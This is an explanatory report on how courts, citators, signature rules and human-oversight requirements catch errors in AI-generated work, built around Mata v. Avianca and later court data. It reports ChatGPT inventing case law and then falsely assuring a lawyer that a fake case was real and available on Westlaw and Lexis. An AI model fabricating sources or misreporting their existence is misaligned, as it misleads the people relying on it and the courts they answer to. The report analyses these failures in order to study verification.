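# How existing professional checks catch errors in AI-generated work

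## What a verification institution is, shown by the first ChatGPT sanctions case

A verification institution is a lasting system of records, duties, checkers and penalties that a field uses to test work before or after relying on it. In courts, opposing lawyers read each other's filings, judges read both, and anyone can look up a cited case in the records of past decisions. Scientific journals have referees, hospitals have second readers for some scans, and software teams have code review and automatic tests. These practices predate the language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text) whose output they now check. They developed in response to human mistakes and dishonesty, and how well they catch a machine's errors has to be determined from evidence.

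Law is a convenient place to start because legal errors leave a public record. The case lawyers usually cite is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in Manhattan decided in June 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes it as the first high-profile instance of a lawyer relying on AI-invented authority in a brief.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata filed this suit in February 2022, and in January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss it because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyers needed an argument that the two-year period had paused while Avianca was in bankruptcy.

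Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, worked at a firm that mostly handled New York state cases. The firm subscribed to a research service called Fastcase, with limited access to federal decisions, and had no account with Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. Schwartz found nothing useful on Fastcase, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from press reports and family and thought was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The reply made the argument without citing any cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

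Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years, read the draft for flow and grammar but did not look at any of the cases it cited.

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law cited", and they listed seven decisions they could not find. The few they had found did not support the points the brief cited them for. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and told nobody. He later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he "just never thought it could be made up".

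The court also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely saying he was on vacation, and on 25 April he filed what purported to be copies or excerpts of eight of them. Schwartz had compiled the documents, and six of the opinions came from ChatGPT.

They had flaws that a reader could see. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, began with a claim over the death of George Varghese. It then switched to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had bumped from an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Its docket number belonged to another case, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the court had never issued the decision.

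*Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023), dated 4 May, then required LoDuca to explain himself in writing and at a hearing. Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that he had used ChatGPT. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. The same day he dismissed Mata's suit because it had been filed too late.

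### The parts of the arrangement

Catching the error depended first on a lookup index, a record anyone can use to check whether a cited source exists. The reference for *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339, which is page 1339 in volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter. That page falls inside a real and unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Anyone can find the mismatch in minutes without knowing aviation law. Schwartz knew of free websites that would have shown it, and he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He still included the case in papers he drafted for LoDuca to sign, so an index is of little use unless somebody wants to act on what it shows.

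Avianca's lawyers found the error in *Mata*. A checker is anyone other than the producer (the person who submits or signs the work) who is in a position to find an error, and these checkers could win their motion by showing that the other side's authorities were worthless. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* points out that reading an opponent's cases is a tactical advantage as well as a professional duty. LoDuca had the same brief two weeks earlier, but he trusted an old colleague and saw no reason to open a single case. By Castel's account, the court did its own search after Avianca complained, so *Mata* is not evidence that a judge would have looked unprompted.

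Schwartz eventually checked whether *Varghese* was real by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it was and that both Westlaw and Lexis carried it. A check is independent if it tends not to miss the same errors as the other checks. Schwartz's check had almost no independence, because he put the question to the program that had produced the error.

The remaining parts are a named signer, a penalty and a public record that somebody corrects. The court knew whom to question because LoDuca had signed. The sanction (a penalty imposed by a court or professional body, from a reprimand to suspension) involved little money, and Castel took into account that the publicity had already embarrassed both men. Correcting the record took some care because Castel attached the fake *Varghese* to his ruling as an exhibit, with a watermark warning against citing it. Legal databases first loaded its text as if it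 were law and then had to correct their copies. By June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined another lawyer.

### What a citator shows

Whether a case exists is the easiest thing to look up, but a lawyer also has to know whether it is still good law, because later courts can overrule or narrow it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database service that lists the later decisions citing a case and shows whether the case still stands. Lexis has Shepard's, Westlaw has KeyCite, and Bloomberg Law has BCite. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) explains that legal editors at these companies read how each new decision treats the cases it cites and attach a label, which the service turns into a coloured flag or symbol. "Overruled" means that a later court rejected the decision, "criticised" means that it found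 fault with the reasoning, and "distinguished" means that it thought the earlier case did not fit the new facts. Widener Law Library advises lawyers to run a citator on their own cases before filing and on the other side's cases when a brief arrives.

A citator flag applies to a whole case, while a brief usually relies on one point in it. *Citators* (Abernathy) notes that one KeyCite signal means the case is no longer good for at least one point of law, so the reader has to find out which one. *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis* (Dixon-Caldwell, 2025) says that a case without a symbol is still good law, but that holds only if the editors have caught and correctly labelled every later decision that damaged it.

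The citation services that lawyers use to check whether a case is still good law have often missed or mislabelled negative treatment by later courts. The law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three services, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, had marked the later decision as treating the earlier one negatively. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reported in 2019 that all three agreed the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Most of the errors were in the editors' labels; the services were better at finding the citing decisions. Every service mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court had overruled. These results date from 2018, and the services may have improved since.

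Citators also don't show whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. A lawyer can cite a decision that is still good law for a proposition it never discusses, and no citator will flag the mismatch.

### What a signature certifies

In civil suits in US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every filing. According to *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025), the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the filing has no improper purpose, its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence. A signer who skips the inquiry violates the rule, but one who makes an honest mistake of law after a proper inquiry does not.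 The duty is also personal. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that signers represent that they have applied their own judgement, so LoDuca could not use his reliance on Schwartz as a defence.

Even so, Richmond observes that lawyers too often sign by rote. LoDuca signed twice, the second time under oath, without checking the cases at all. The rule made him responsible for the brief but didn't affect whether he read it.

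A sanctions inquiry can begin in two ways. The opponent can serve a motion for sanctions, which gives the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. If the dispute continues, the court asks whether the signer acted reasonably, judged by an objective standard. The court can also act on its own by ordering the signer to show cause, meaning to explain why it should not impose a penalty. This route has no 21-day grace period, and federal appeals courts disagree about the standard. Some keep the objective test, while others, including the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New York, require subjective bad faith.

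In *Mata*, the court raised sanctions on its own initiative, so carelessness alone could not justify a fine. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by making no inquiry at all and falsely claiming to be on vacation. He found that Schwartz did so by not disclosing that he had been unable to find one of the cases, and by later claiming that ChatGPT had merely "supplemented" his research. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the two had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. Rule 11 also limits any sanction to what is enough to deter the same lawyer or others from repeating the conduct.

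Professional ethics adds a duty to correct. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, and New York's version, which Castel quoted, also forbids leaving one uncorrected. Whether a lawyer has breached the rule therefore depends largely on what the lawyer knew. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a lawyer who unwittingly files an invented case has failed in competence and diligence. They argue that the lawyer breaches candour by standing by the case after learning, or having strong reason to suspect, that it is false. That is close to what happened in *Mata* between March and May.

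The Association's Formal Opinion 512 followed in July 2024. It applies the existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, supervision and honest billing, to generative AI, and it directs lawyers to understand what these tools can and cannot do before using them on client work. The opinion is advisory. Lawyers will now find it much harder to claim, as Schwartz did, that they had no idea a chatbot could invent a case, but the opinion does not give anyone new the job of checking for invented cases.

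### Why language models invent references

A search engine retrieves stored documents, whereas a language model builds its answer by predicting one plausible token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Restrepo and colleagues stress that a language model is not a database of verified authorities. The prediction step itself does not compare the result with a list of real cases. Legal citations are easy to imitate this way because they have a rigid form: two party names, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many thousands of them can fill in the form with likely-looking parts whether or not the combination exists. Schwartz's prompts increased the risk of invented cases by asking for decisions in favour of an argument that had little or no real authority behind it.

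Restrepo and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of when sound output turns into fabrication. They reduce the model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier text when predicting what comes next, and represent four kinds of legal content as short vectors. At each step, the output is whichever kind best matches a weighted average of the text so far. In their simulated brief, six steps of correct analysis come before the first invented case, which would explain how a lawyer who spot-checks the opening pages could wrongly trust the rest. But the result depends heavily on the numbers they chose. With those vectors, a context of only correct analysis gives falsehood a score of 0.72 and more correct analysis 0.64, so a long enough run of good output always ends in a bad one. They describe the model as an intentional simplification, and it is best read as an illustration.

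In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to verify.

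### Kinds of citation error

Those percentages cover only references that lead to no real case or to a case with a different name. Liu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error in court filings, and the filings in *Mata* contained at least four of them. All but the first of the *Mata* examples below come from the fake *Varghese* opinion, which itself cited other cases.

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
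|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | Looking up the reference |
| Name and reference belong to different real cases | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real Supreme Court case, with a reference that leads to *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* | Looking up the reference and comparing names |
| Wrong page within the right case | Page 511 given for a passage on page 514 (a test item from Liu and colleagues) | Opening the opinion at that page |
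| Misquotation | Words attributed to *El Al v. Tseng* that the opinion does not contain | Searching the full text |
| Misrepresented source | *In re Rimstat*, cited on bankruptcy stays, which concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct | Reading the opinion and judging what it supports |

A lookup index reveals the first two. Detecting wrong pages and misquotations requires the text of the opinion, and free access to that is incomplete. Demir and Canbaz tried to retrieve 329 decisions from CourtListener, a free public archive, and obtained the full text of 239. Some of the missing decisions were not in the archive, and others had references that it could not resolve.

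The hardest error to catch is a misrepresented source, meaning a real source cited for something it does not say. The reader must understand both the case and the argument to spot it, and lawyers can disagree in good faith about what a decision stands for. *Mata* is famous for its invented cases, but Castel also noted that only one of the real authorities in the brief supported the point it was cited for, and one more did so in part. If ChatGPT had supplied only real but misrepresented cases, every citation would have passed a lookup, and Avianca would have had to argue about what the cases meant.

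### Catch rate

The catch rate of a check is the share of the errors present in the work that the check finds before anyone relies on it:

catch rate = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + errors missed)

*Mata* adds to the caught errors in the numerator of this fraction but doesn't show how many errors went uncaught. A hundred caught fabrications could be a hundred out of 110, a catch rate of 91%, or a hundred out of 10,000, which is 1%. Reported cases have multiplied since 2023, but the rise could come from more errors, more checking or judges' greater readiness to write about what they find. UNC Law Library says of its own tally that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and then only if the court reported it. Counts of caught errors also vary by source. In early June 2026, Lexis had attached its warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. Some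 catches may go uncounted because a lawyer who withdraws a bad filing within the 21 days allowed by Rule 11 may never appear in a sanctions ruling.

Hellyer's figures for citators have a milder form of the same problem. The sample included only pairs of cases that at least one service had flagged, so it left out any negative treatment that all three services missed. The true miss rates may therefore be higher.

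One way to measure a check's catch rate, which computer scientists call recall, is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and altered citations in half of them. They added 300 model-written case summaries that they had checked by hand, so they knew where the errors were in the whole test set. GPT-5, equipped with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. But it had been instructed to look for bad citations, while a lawyer answering a brief under deadline has other things to do. The other way is an audit, in which researchers recheck a sample of finished work whether or not anyone has complained about it. An audit finds only the errors its method can detect, so one that only checks whether cited sources exist will miss every real source that the work misrepresents.

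## Theory of when people check and when they do not

A check catches errors only if someone does it. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief without looking up any of the cases it cited. Economists explain lapses like this by comparing the time and effort a check takes with what the person expects to gain from it. The effort and the gain are different for the person who submits the work and the people who read it, and each side's choice about whether to check affects the other's.

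### The producer's choice

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders, on this view, have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover all violations, from murder to tax evasion and traffic offences, and it extends easily to a lawyer who files a brief without checking it. A producer who thinks only about money checks when

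cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a brief's citations takes $600 of a lawyer's time. The brief has a 20% chance of containing a fabricated citation, someone would catch it half the time, and the penalty is $5,000, the same as the fine in *Mata*. The expected loss from filing without checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $500, which is less than $600, so the lawyer skips the check.

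A modest change in any of these numbers would reverse the lawyer's decision. The lawyer would check if the penalty rose above $6,000, if the chance of being caught rose above 60%, or if a better lookup tool cut the cost below $500. Losses other than fines also count, and a lost motion, a malpractice claim or a departing client may cost far more than $5,000. But few checks are perfect, and a check that finds 80% of fabrications saves the lawyer an average of $400 instead of $500.

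A brief with more citations is more likely to contain an error. At the 1.23% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the best GPT-4o version, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation, if the errors are independent. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is 74%, and the expected loss in the example rises to about $1,860.

The calculation uses the producer's own estimate of these chances, which may be badly wrong. Steven Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. A lawyer who puts the chance of a fabrication at zero expects to lose nothing by skipping the check, however large the fine. A widely reported sanction may influence such lawyers more by showing them that chatbots invent cases than by threatening a penalty.

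In the formula, doubling either the chance of being caught or the size of the penalty doubles the expected loss. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offending more than the size of the penalty does. He remarked that none of the prominent theories helped explain why.

### When readers respond to the penalty

Becker's calculation treats the chance of being caught as fixed. George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. Unlike the chance of rain, which does not change when people leave their umbrellas at home, the chance of being caught speeding depends on how drivers and police respond to each other. Police who see nobody speeding, for example, have less reason to patrol.

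The same applies to lawyers and their opponents. Suppose an opponent can look up every citation in a brief for $200 and would gain $2,000 by exposing a fabrication. If lawyers never checked their citations, a fifth of briefs would contain a fabrication, so opponents would look because they would gain $400 on average, more than the $200 cost. If opponents always looked, a lawyer who didn't check would face an expected penalty of $1,000, so lawyers would check. Opponents would then find nothing and stop looking, and lawyers would stop checking again.

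The only stable outcome is for each side to check some of the time, at rates that leave the other side indifferent between checking and not checking. Opponents are indifferent when half of lawyers skip the check, because 0.5 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $200. Lawyers are indifferent when opponents check 60% of briefs, because 0.2 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $600.

If the court doubles the penalty to $10,000, opponents need to look at only 30% of briefs to keep lawyers indifferent between checking and skipping. Half of lawyers still skip the check, because that share depends only on the opponent's cost and gain. Tsebelis proved that, in general, a higher penalty does not change how often people break a rule at equilibrium, but reduces how often others enforce it. Fewer lawyers would skip if opponents gained more from exposing a fabrication or spent less on looking. If exposing one were worth $4,000, or if looking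 cost $100, the share of lawyers who skip would fall from 50% to 25%.

Tsebelis accepted that violations may drop for a while after a penalty rises, until enforcers notice and relax. His long-run result therefore requires that enforcers be free to relax. If a court committed to checking every citation in every brief, a higher penalty could not reduce the chance of being caught, and Becker's conclusion would hold again. The result also requires people to reason several steps ahead about each other. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) argued from laboratory experiments that people do this only to a limited degree, and that this is why punishment does deter crime. Court records are needed to determine whether fines have reduced fabricated citations.

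### The checker's choice in Cao's model

Wenjun Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models the choice from the reader's side. An evaluator, such as an editor, a funder or a hiring committee, receives a piece of work and decides whether to inspect it closely. Some work rests on what Cao calls human temporal learning, the knowledge a person builds up through long engagement with a problem. The rest comes mainly from generative tools. The evaluator inspects when

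g × Δq ≥ c_v

- g, verification ability, is how reliably the available inspection tells the two kinds of work apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).
- Δq, the quality gap, is how much more the evaluator values work based on human learning, in the same units as the cost.
- c_v, verification cost, is the cost of inspecting one item closely, including expert time to check citations, audit methods and trace the reasoning.

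If g is 0.5 and the gap in quality, Δq, is $1,000, inspection is worth $500, so an evaluator who can inspect for $400 will do so. Generative tools reproduce the formatting, citation patterns and polish that readers once took as signs of care. If that lowers g to 0.3, inspection is worth only $300 and the evaluator stops inspecting, even though the gap in quality has not changed.

Cao's main concern is what happens after evaluators stop inspecting work. They then reward all work at its average value, which depends on λ, the share that rests on human learning. Suppose this careful work is worth 100 and costs 70 to produce, while other work is worth 40. When λ is 60%, the average reward is 76, which covers careful producers' costs. When λ is 40%, the average is 64, so some of them leave, which lowers the average further. Cao calls this spiral value collapse. It is a case of adverse selection,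 in which buyers who cannot judge quality drive good sellers out of a market.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to errors. First, the simple condition leaves out how common bad work is, although Cao's appendix accounts for this by letting the value of inspection depend on λ. A reader who expects one brief in a hundred to contain a fabrication has much less reason to check than one who expects one in five. Second, the model is about where work came from, while a lookup index shows whether a citation is real, not who or what wrote it. Applying the condition to catching errors requires redefining g as the chance that a check finds an error and Δq as what the reader gains by finding it.

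Cao sorts fields into four stages according to how far verification has eroded.

| Stage | Cao's main examples | Reason inspection continues or stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intact verification | Clinical medicine | Risks to patients make Δq large, so clinicians still review AI-drafted notes |
| 2. Sanctions maintain verification | Legal practice | Penalties keep Δq large enough to justify a costly check |
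| 3. Volume overwhelms verification | Scientific publishing; security reports to software projects | Reviewers could check any one item but cannot check all that arrive |
| 4. Source-blind rewards | Video, music and social media platforms | Clicks and viewing time decide the reward, whatever the source |

The evidence for this ordering is uneven. For medicine, Cao cites studies in which clinician review remained part of the workflow, but they do not show how many errors it catches. For law, Cao states that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because skipping the check would leave them worse off, but does not measure how many do. The evidence for science is more direct. Cao cites an examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, which found at least 50 with fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The examination did not count the fabrications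 that reviewers caught, so it gives no catch rate.

### Whether a sanction belongs in the quality gap

Δq is what an evaluator gains by telling good work from bad. Cao's account of law says penalties keep Δq large, but a penalty falls on the producer and does not necessarily benefit the evaluator. In *Mata*, the fine went to the court, and Avianca's lawyers, who were the evaluators, received none of it.

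The account works if the evaluator is the lawyer who signs the brief. Cao's appendix includes filing an erroneous brief among the mistakes that a buyer avoids by inspecting, which makes the lawyer the buyer and the chatbot the supplier. A penalty then increases the lawyer's loss from accepting a bad draft. But the lawyer incurs it only if somebody else finds the error, so Δq must include the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, which turns Cao's condition into Becker's calculation.

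A larger fine gives neither the opponent nor the judge more reason to check a brief after it is filed. An opponent gains by winning the motion and discrediting the other side, and a judge gains by not relying on a case that does not exist. But if the opponent has asked for sanctions, Rule 11 allows the court to make the offender pay some or all of the opponent's resulting legal fees. That lowers the opponent's net cost of checking, at least when the check finds something.

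Legal penalties therefore depend on readers who have their own reasons to check. If opponents and judges stopped checking, signers would have no chance of being caught, and even a large fine would not deter them. Fields whose readers gain little from finding errors cannot make up for this just by punishing authors more. A journal can retract a paper and ban its author, but a volunteer referee who spends an afternoon finding a false reference is hardly better off for it.

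### Repeated and partial checks

Readers also repeat each other's checks. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it themselves. If ten readers each spend $60 of time confirming the same references, they spend $600 on work that one trusted check could have done. Small time savings per check, such as those from a working link beside each reference, add up across readers in the same way.

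Readers short of time usually check a sample. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models how confident a reader should be in a whole document after finding no errors in a sample, a quantity called the predictive value of pass. This value falls as the document gets longer if the amount of checking stays fixed, and it is lowest when errors are sparse.

As a simplified example, suppose half of all briefs are clean and half contain exactly one fabricated citation, and a reader checks five citations at random and finds nothing wrong. If the brief has ten citations, the chance that it is clean rises from 50% to 67%. If it has fifty, the chance rises only to 53%, because five checks would probably miss a single bad citation. If each faulty fifty-citation brief had five fabrications instead of one, the same five clean checks would raise the chance to 63%.

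### Several checkers in a row

Many institutions respond to weak checking by adding another checker. If three people each catch half of the errors and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But if each relies on the other two, reads less carefully and catches only 10%, the share missed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. One diligent reader working alone would miss 50%. Three readers together miss more than that if each catches less than about 21%.

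Relying on others can be reasonable given what a reader believes. Suppose a brief has a 20% chance of containing an error, and two careful readers, each with an even chance of catching it, have passed the brief. The chance that an error remains is then about 6%, and a third reader has little reason to spend an hour looking for it. If the first two readers each had only a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that an error remains is about 17%. The third reader sees the same two approvals in both cases and cannot tell how likely the first two were to catch an error. LoDuca was in this position when he trusted Schwartz.

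Readers can also miss the same errors when they all work diligently. Suppose half of the errors are easy to catch, such as invented cases, and each reader catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, such as misrepresented sources, and each reader catches 10% of them. Each reader then catches half of the errors overall. Three readers together miss 36.5% of the errors, almost three times the 12.5% given by multiplying their individual miss rates, and nearly all of the missed errors are hard ones. Adding a fourth reader of the same kind would help less than adding one who uses a different method, such as an expert who knows the cases.

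### Green's critique of required human oversight

Governments that use algorithms to help make decisions often require an official to review the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human reviewer reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

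One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. Because the court had concerns about the score, it required written warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. Judges who read such warnings may still be unable to tell a wrong score from a right one, and on Green's argument the court's confidence in them allowed a doubtful tool to stay in use. Workload makes the problem worse. In 2025, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reported his comment that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules.

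Weak review is better than none only if the agency would have used the system anyway. In that case, a reviewer who catches 10% of a system's 500 errors spares 50 people a wrong decision. But if the agency adopted the system because a reviewer would check it, the reviewer's presence helped cause the other 450 errors. Whether weak review helps therefore depends largely on what agencies would do without the requirement, which a study of reviewers' accuracy does not measure.

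Defenders can also say that a named official gives people someone to appeal to and hold responsible. Green worries that the blame then falls on a front-line worker who neither chose the system nor had time to question it. They can also reply that his critique fits some checkers better than others. An official working through a queue of recommendations gains little from finding an error, whereas Avianca's lawyers had a reason to look for errors because they were trying to win a motion.

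Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Requiring evidence amounts to making the agency measure how often reviewers catch errors before it relies on them. The public review is more doubtful, because the people assessing the agency's case may also be busy and inclined to trust it.

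### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include certain safety components of products and certain systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Some AI tools for courts are also high-risk, but a private lawyer's use of a chatbot to draft a brief generally is not.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the provision, says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

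- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

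None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of the area they are used in, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

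Of the factors in the checker's choice, the article mostly addresses the ability to find an error (g) and the power to act on it. It does not set a catch rate, a maximum caseload or a reward for finding mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider only has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the organisation using the system, where motivation and working conditions also contribute to it. A separate article requires that organisation to assign competent people but leaves the duty about automation bias with the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias will be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what the correct outcome was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that clear standards for "effective" oversight are still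 hard to define.

The two-person rule comes closest to requiring an independent check. If each person caught half of the false matches and their misses were independent, a quarter would get past both. But both look at the same match from the same system, and two similar faces may fool them both.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Becker's calculation implies that lawyers will file fewer fabricated citations as courts raise the penalty. Tsebelis's calculation implies that in the long run lawyers will file as many as before, and opposing lawyers will check citations less often. Only an audit could show which prediction is right, because the number of sanctions rulings falls both when lawyers make fewer errors and when readers stop checking for them.

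If readers check only when they stand to gain, they should catch the largest share of errors where a well-funded opponent reads the work, and a smaller share where the opponent has no lawyer or the reader is an unpaid referee. They should also catch far more fabricated citations than misrepresented sources, which take more work to check. As documents get longer and checking time stays the same, more errors should get through.

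An experiment could test whether people check less carefully when they believe others have checked the same work. Researchers would plant errors in a document and tell half of the readers that two colleagues had already approved it. If those readers caught as many errors as the rest, that would be evidence against the explanation that checkers rely on each other, and adding checkers would look more worthwhile.

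Green's critique implies that a rule adding a human reviewer will catch few additional errors if it does not give the reviewer more time, better information or a reason to look. A large rise in the catch rate after such a rule would be evidence against the critique. Cao says the four-stage ordering would be in doubt if experts could routinely tell human from AI-generated work, at reasonable cost and at the volume institutions now receive.

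## What court records show about fabricated citations and penalties

Most counts of fabricated citations in court come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. He had noticed that little data existed on how often people filed material invented by language models. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases in dozens of countries. His coverage is strongest in the United States, where court information is easier to obtain.

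### What counts as a case

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court finds or implies that a party relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Most entries involve fabricated citations, but he also records false quotations, misrepresented sources and reliance on repealed laws. The people responsible include lawyers, litigants representing themselves, expert witnesses, prosecutors and a few judges.

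The database leaves out fabricated citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew before the court wrote about them, or that a judge disregarded without comment. MPR News (2025) reported in July that Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more".

### Growth in 2025 and decline in 2026

Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) noted 116 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in late May 2025, and MPR News reported 206 in July. The total was 712 by 29 December, with about 90% of the decisions from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin listed 1,352 cases in late April 2026, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 on 4 June. In October, Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cited a total of 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026.

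Quarterly counts of decisions are more informative than a running total, which can only rise. Robert reports that decisions fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. He had found only 712 by the end of December 2025, so he added about a quarter of the 944 later. A similar delay would lower the most recent quarters' figures the most.

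Delay probably does not explain all of it, because the database is also growing more slowly. It gained about 5.3 cases a day between 29 December and 4 June, 5.0 a day from then until 10 October, and 3.4 a day from then until 23 November. The total for 10 October, 2,184 cases, comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. These rates also depend on how much time Charlotin spends looking for cases, and he told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

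Courts can also rule on filings long after they are submitted. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling on a brief from the previous year. The 2026 figures therefore partly reflect the models and habits of 2025.

### Why Lexis and Westlaw count fewer decisions

UNC Law Library compared its 5 June 2026 counts of the Lexis and Westlaw warnings with Charlotin's US figures from the start of that month.

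| Source | Federal courts | State and territorial courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US cases | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 10% of each other. Nearly three-quarters of the gap between Charlotin and each company comes from state courts, probably because Charlotin accepts decisions from any source, including reader submissions, while the companies can label only the decisions they carry.

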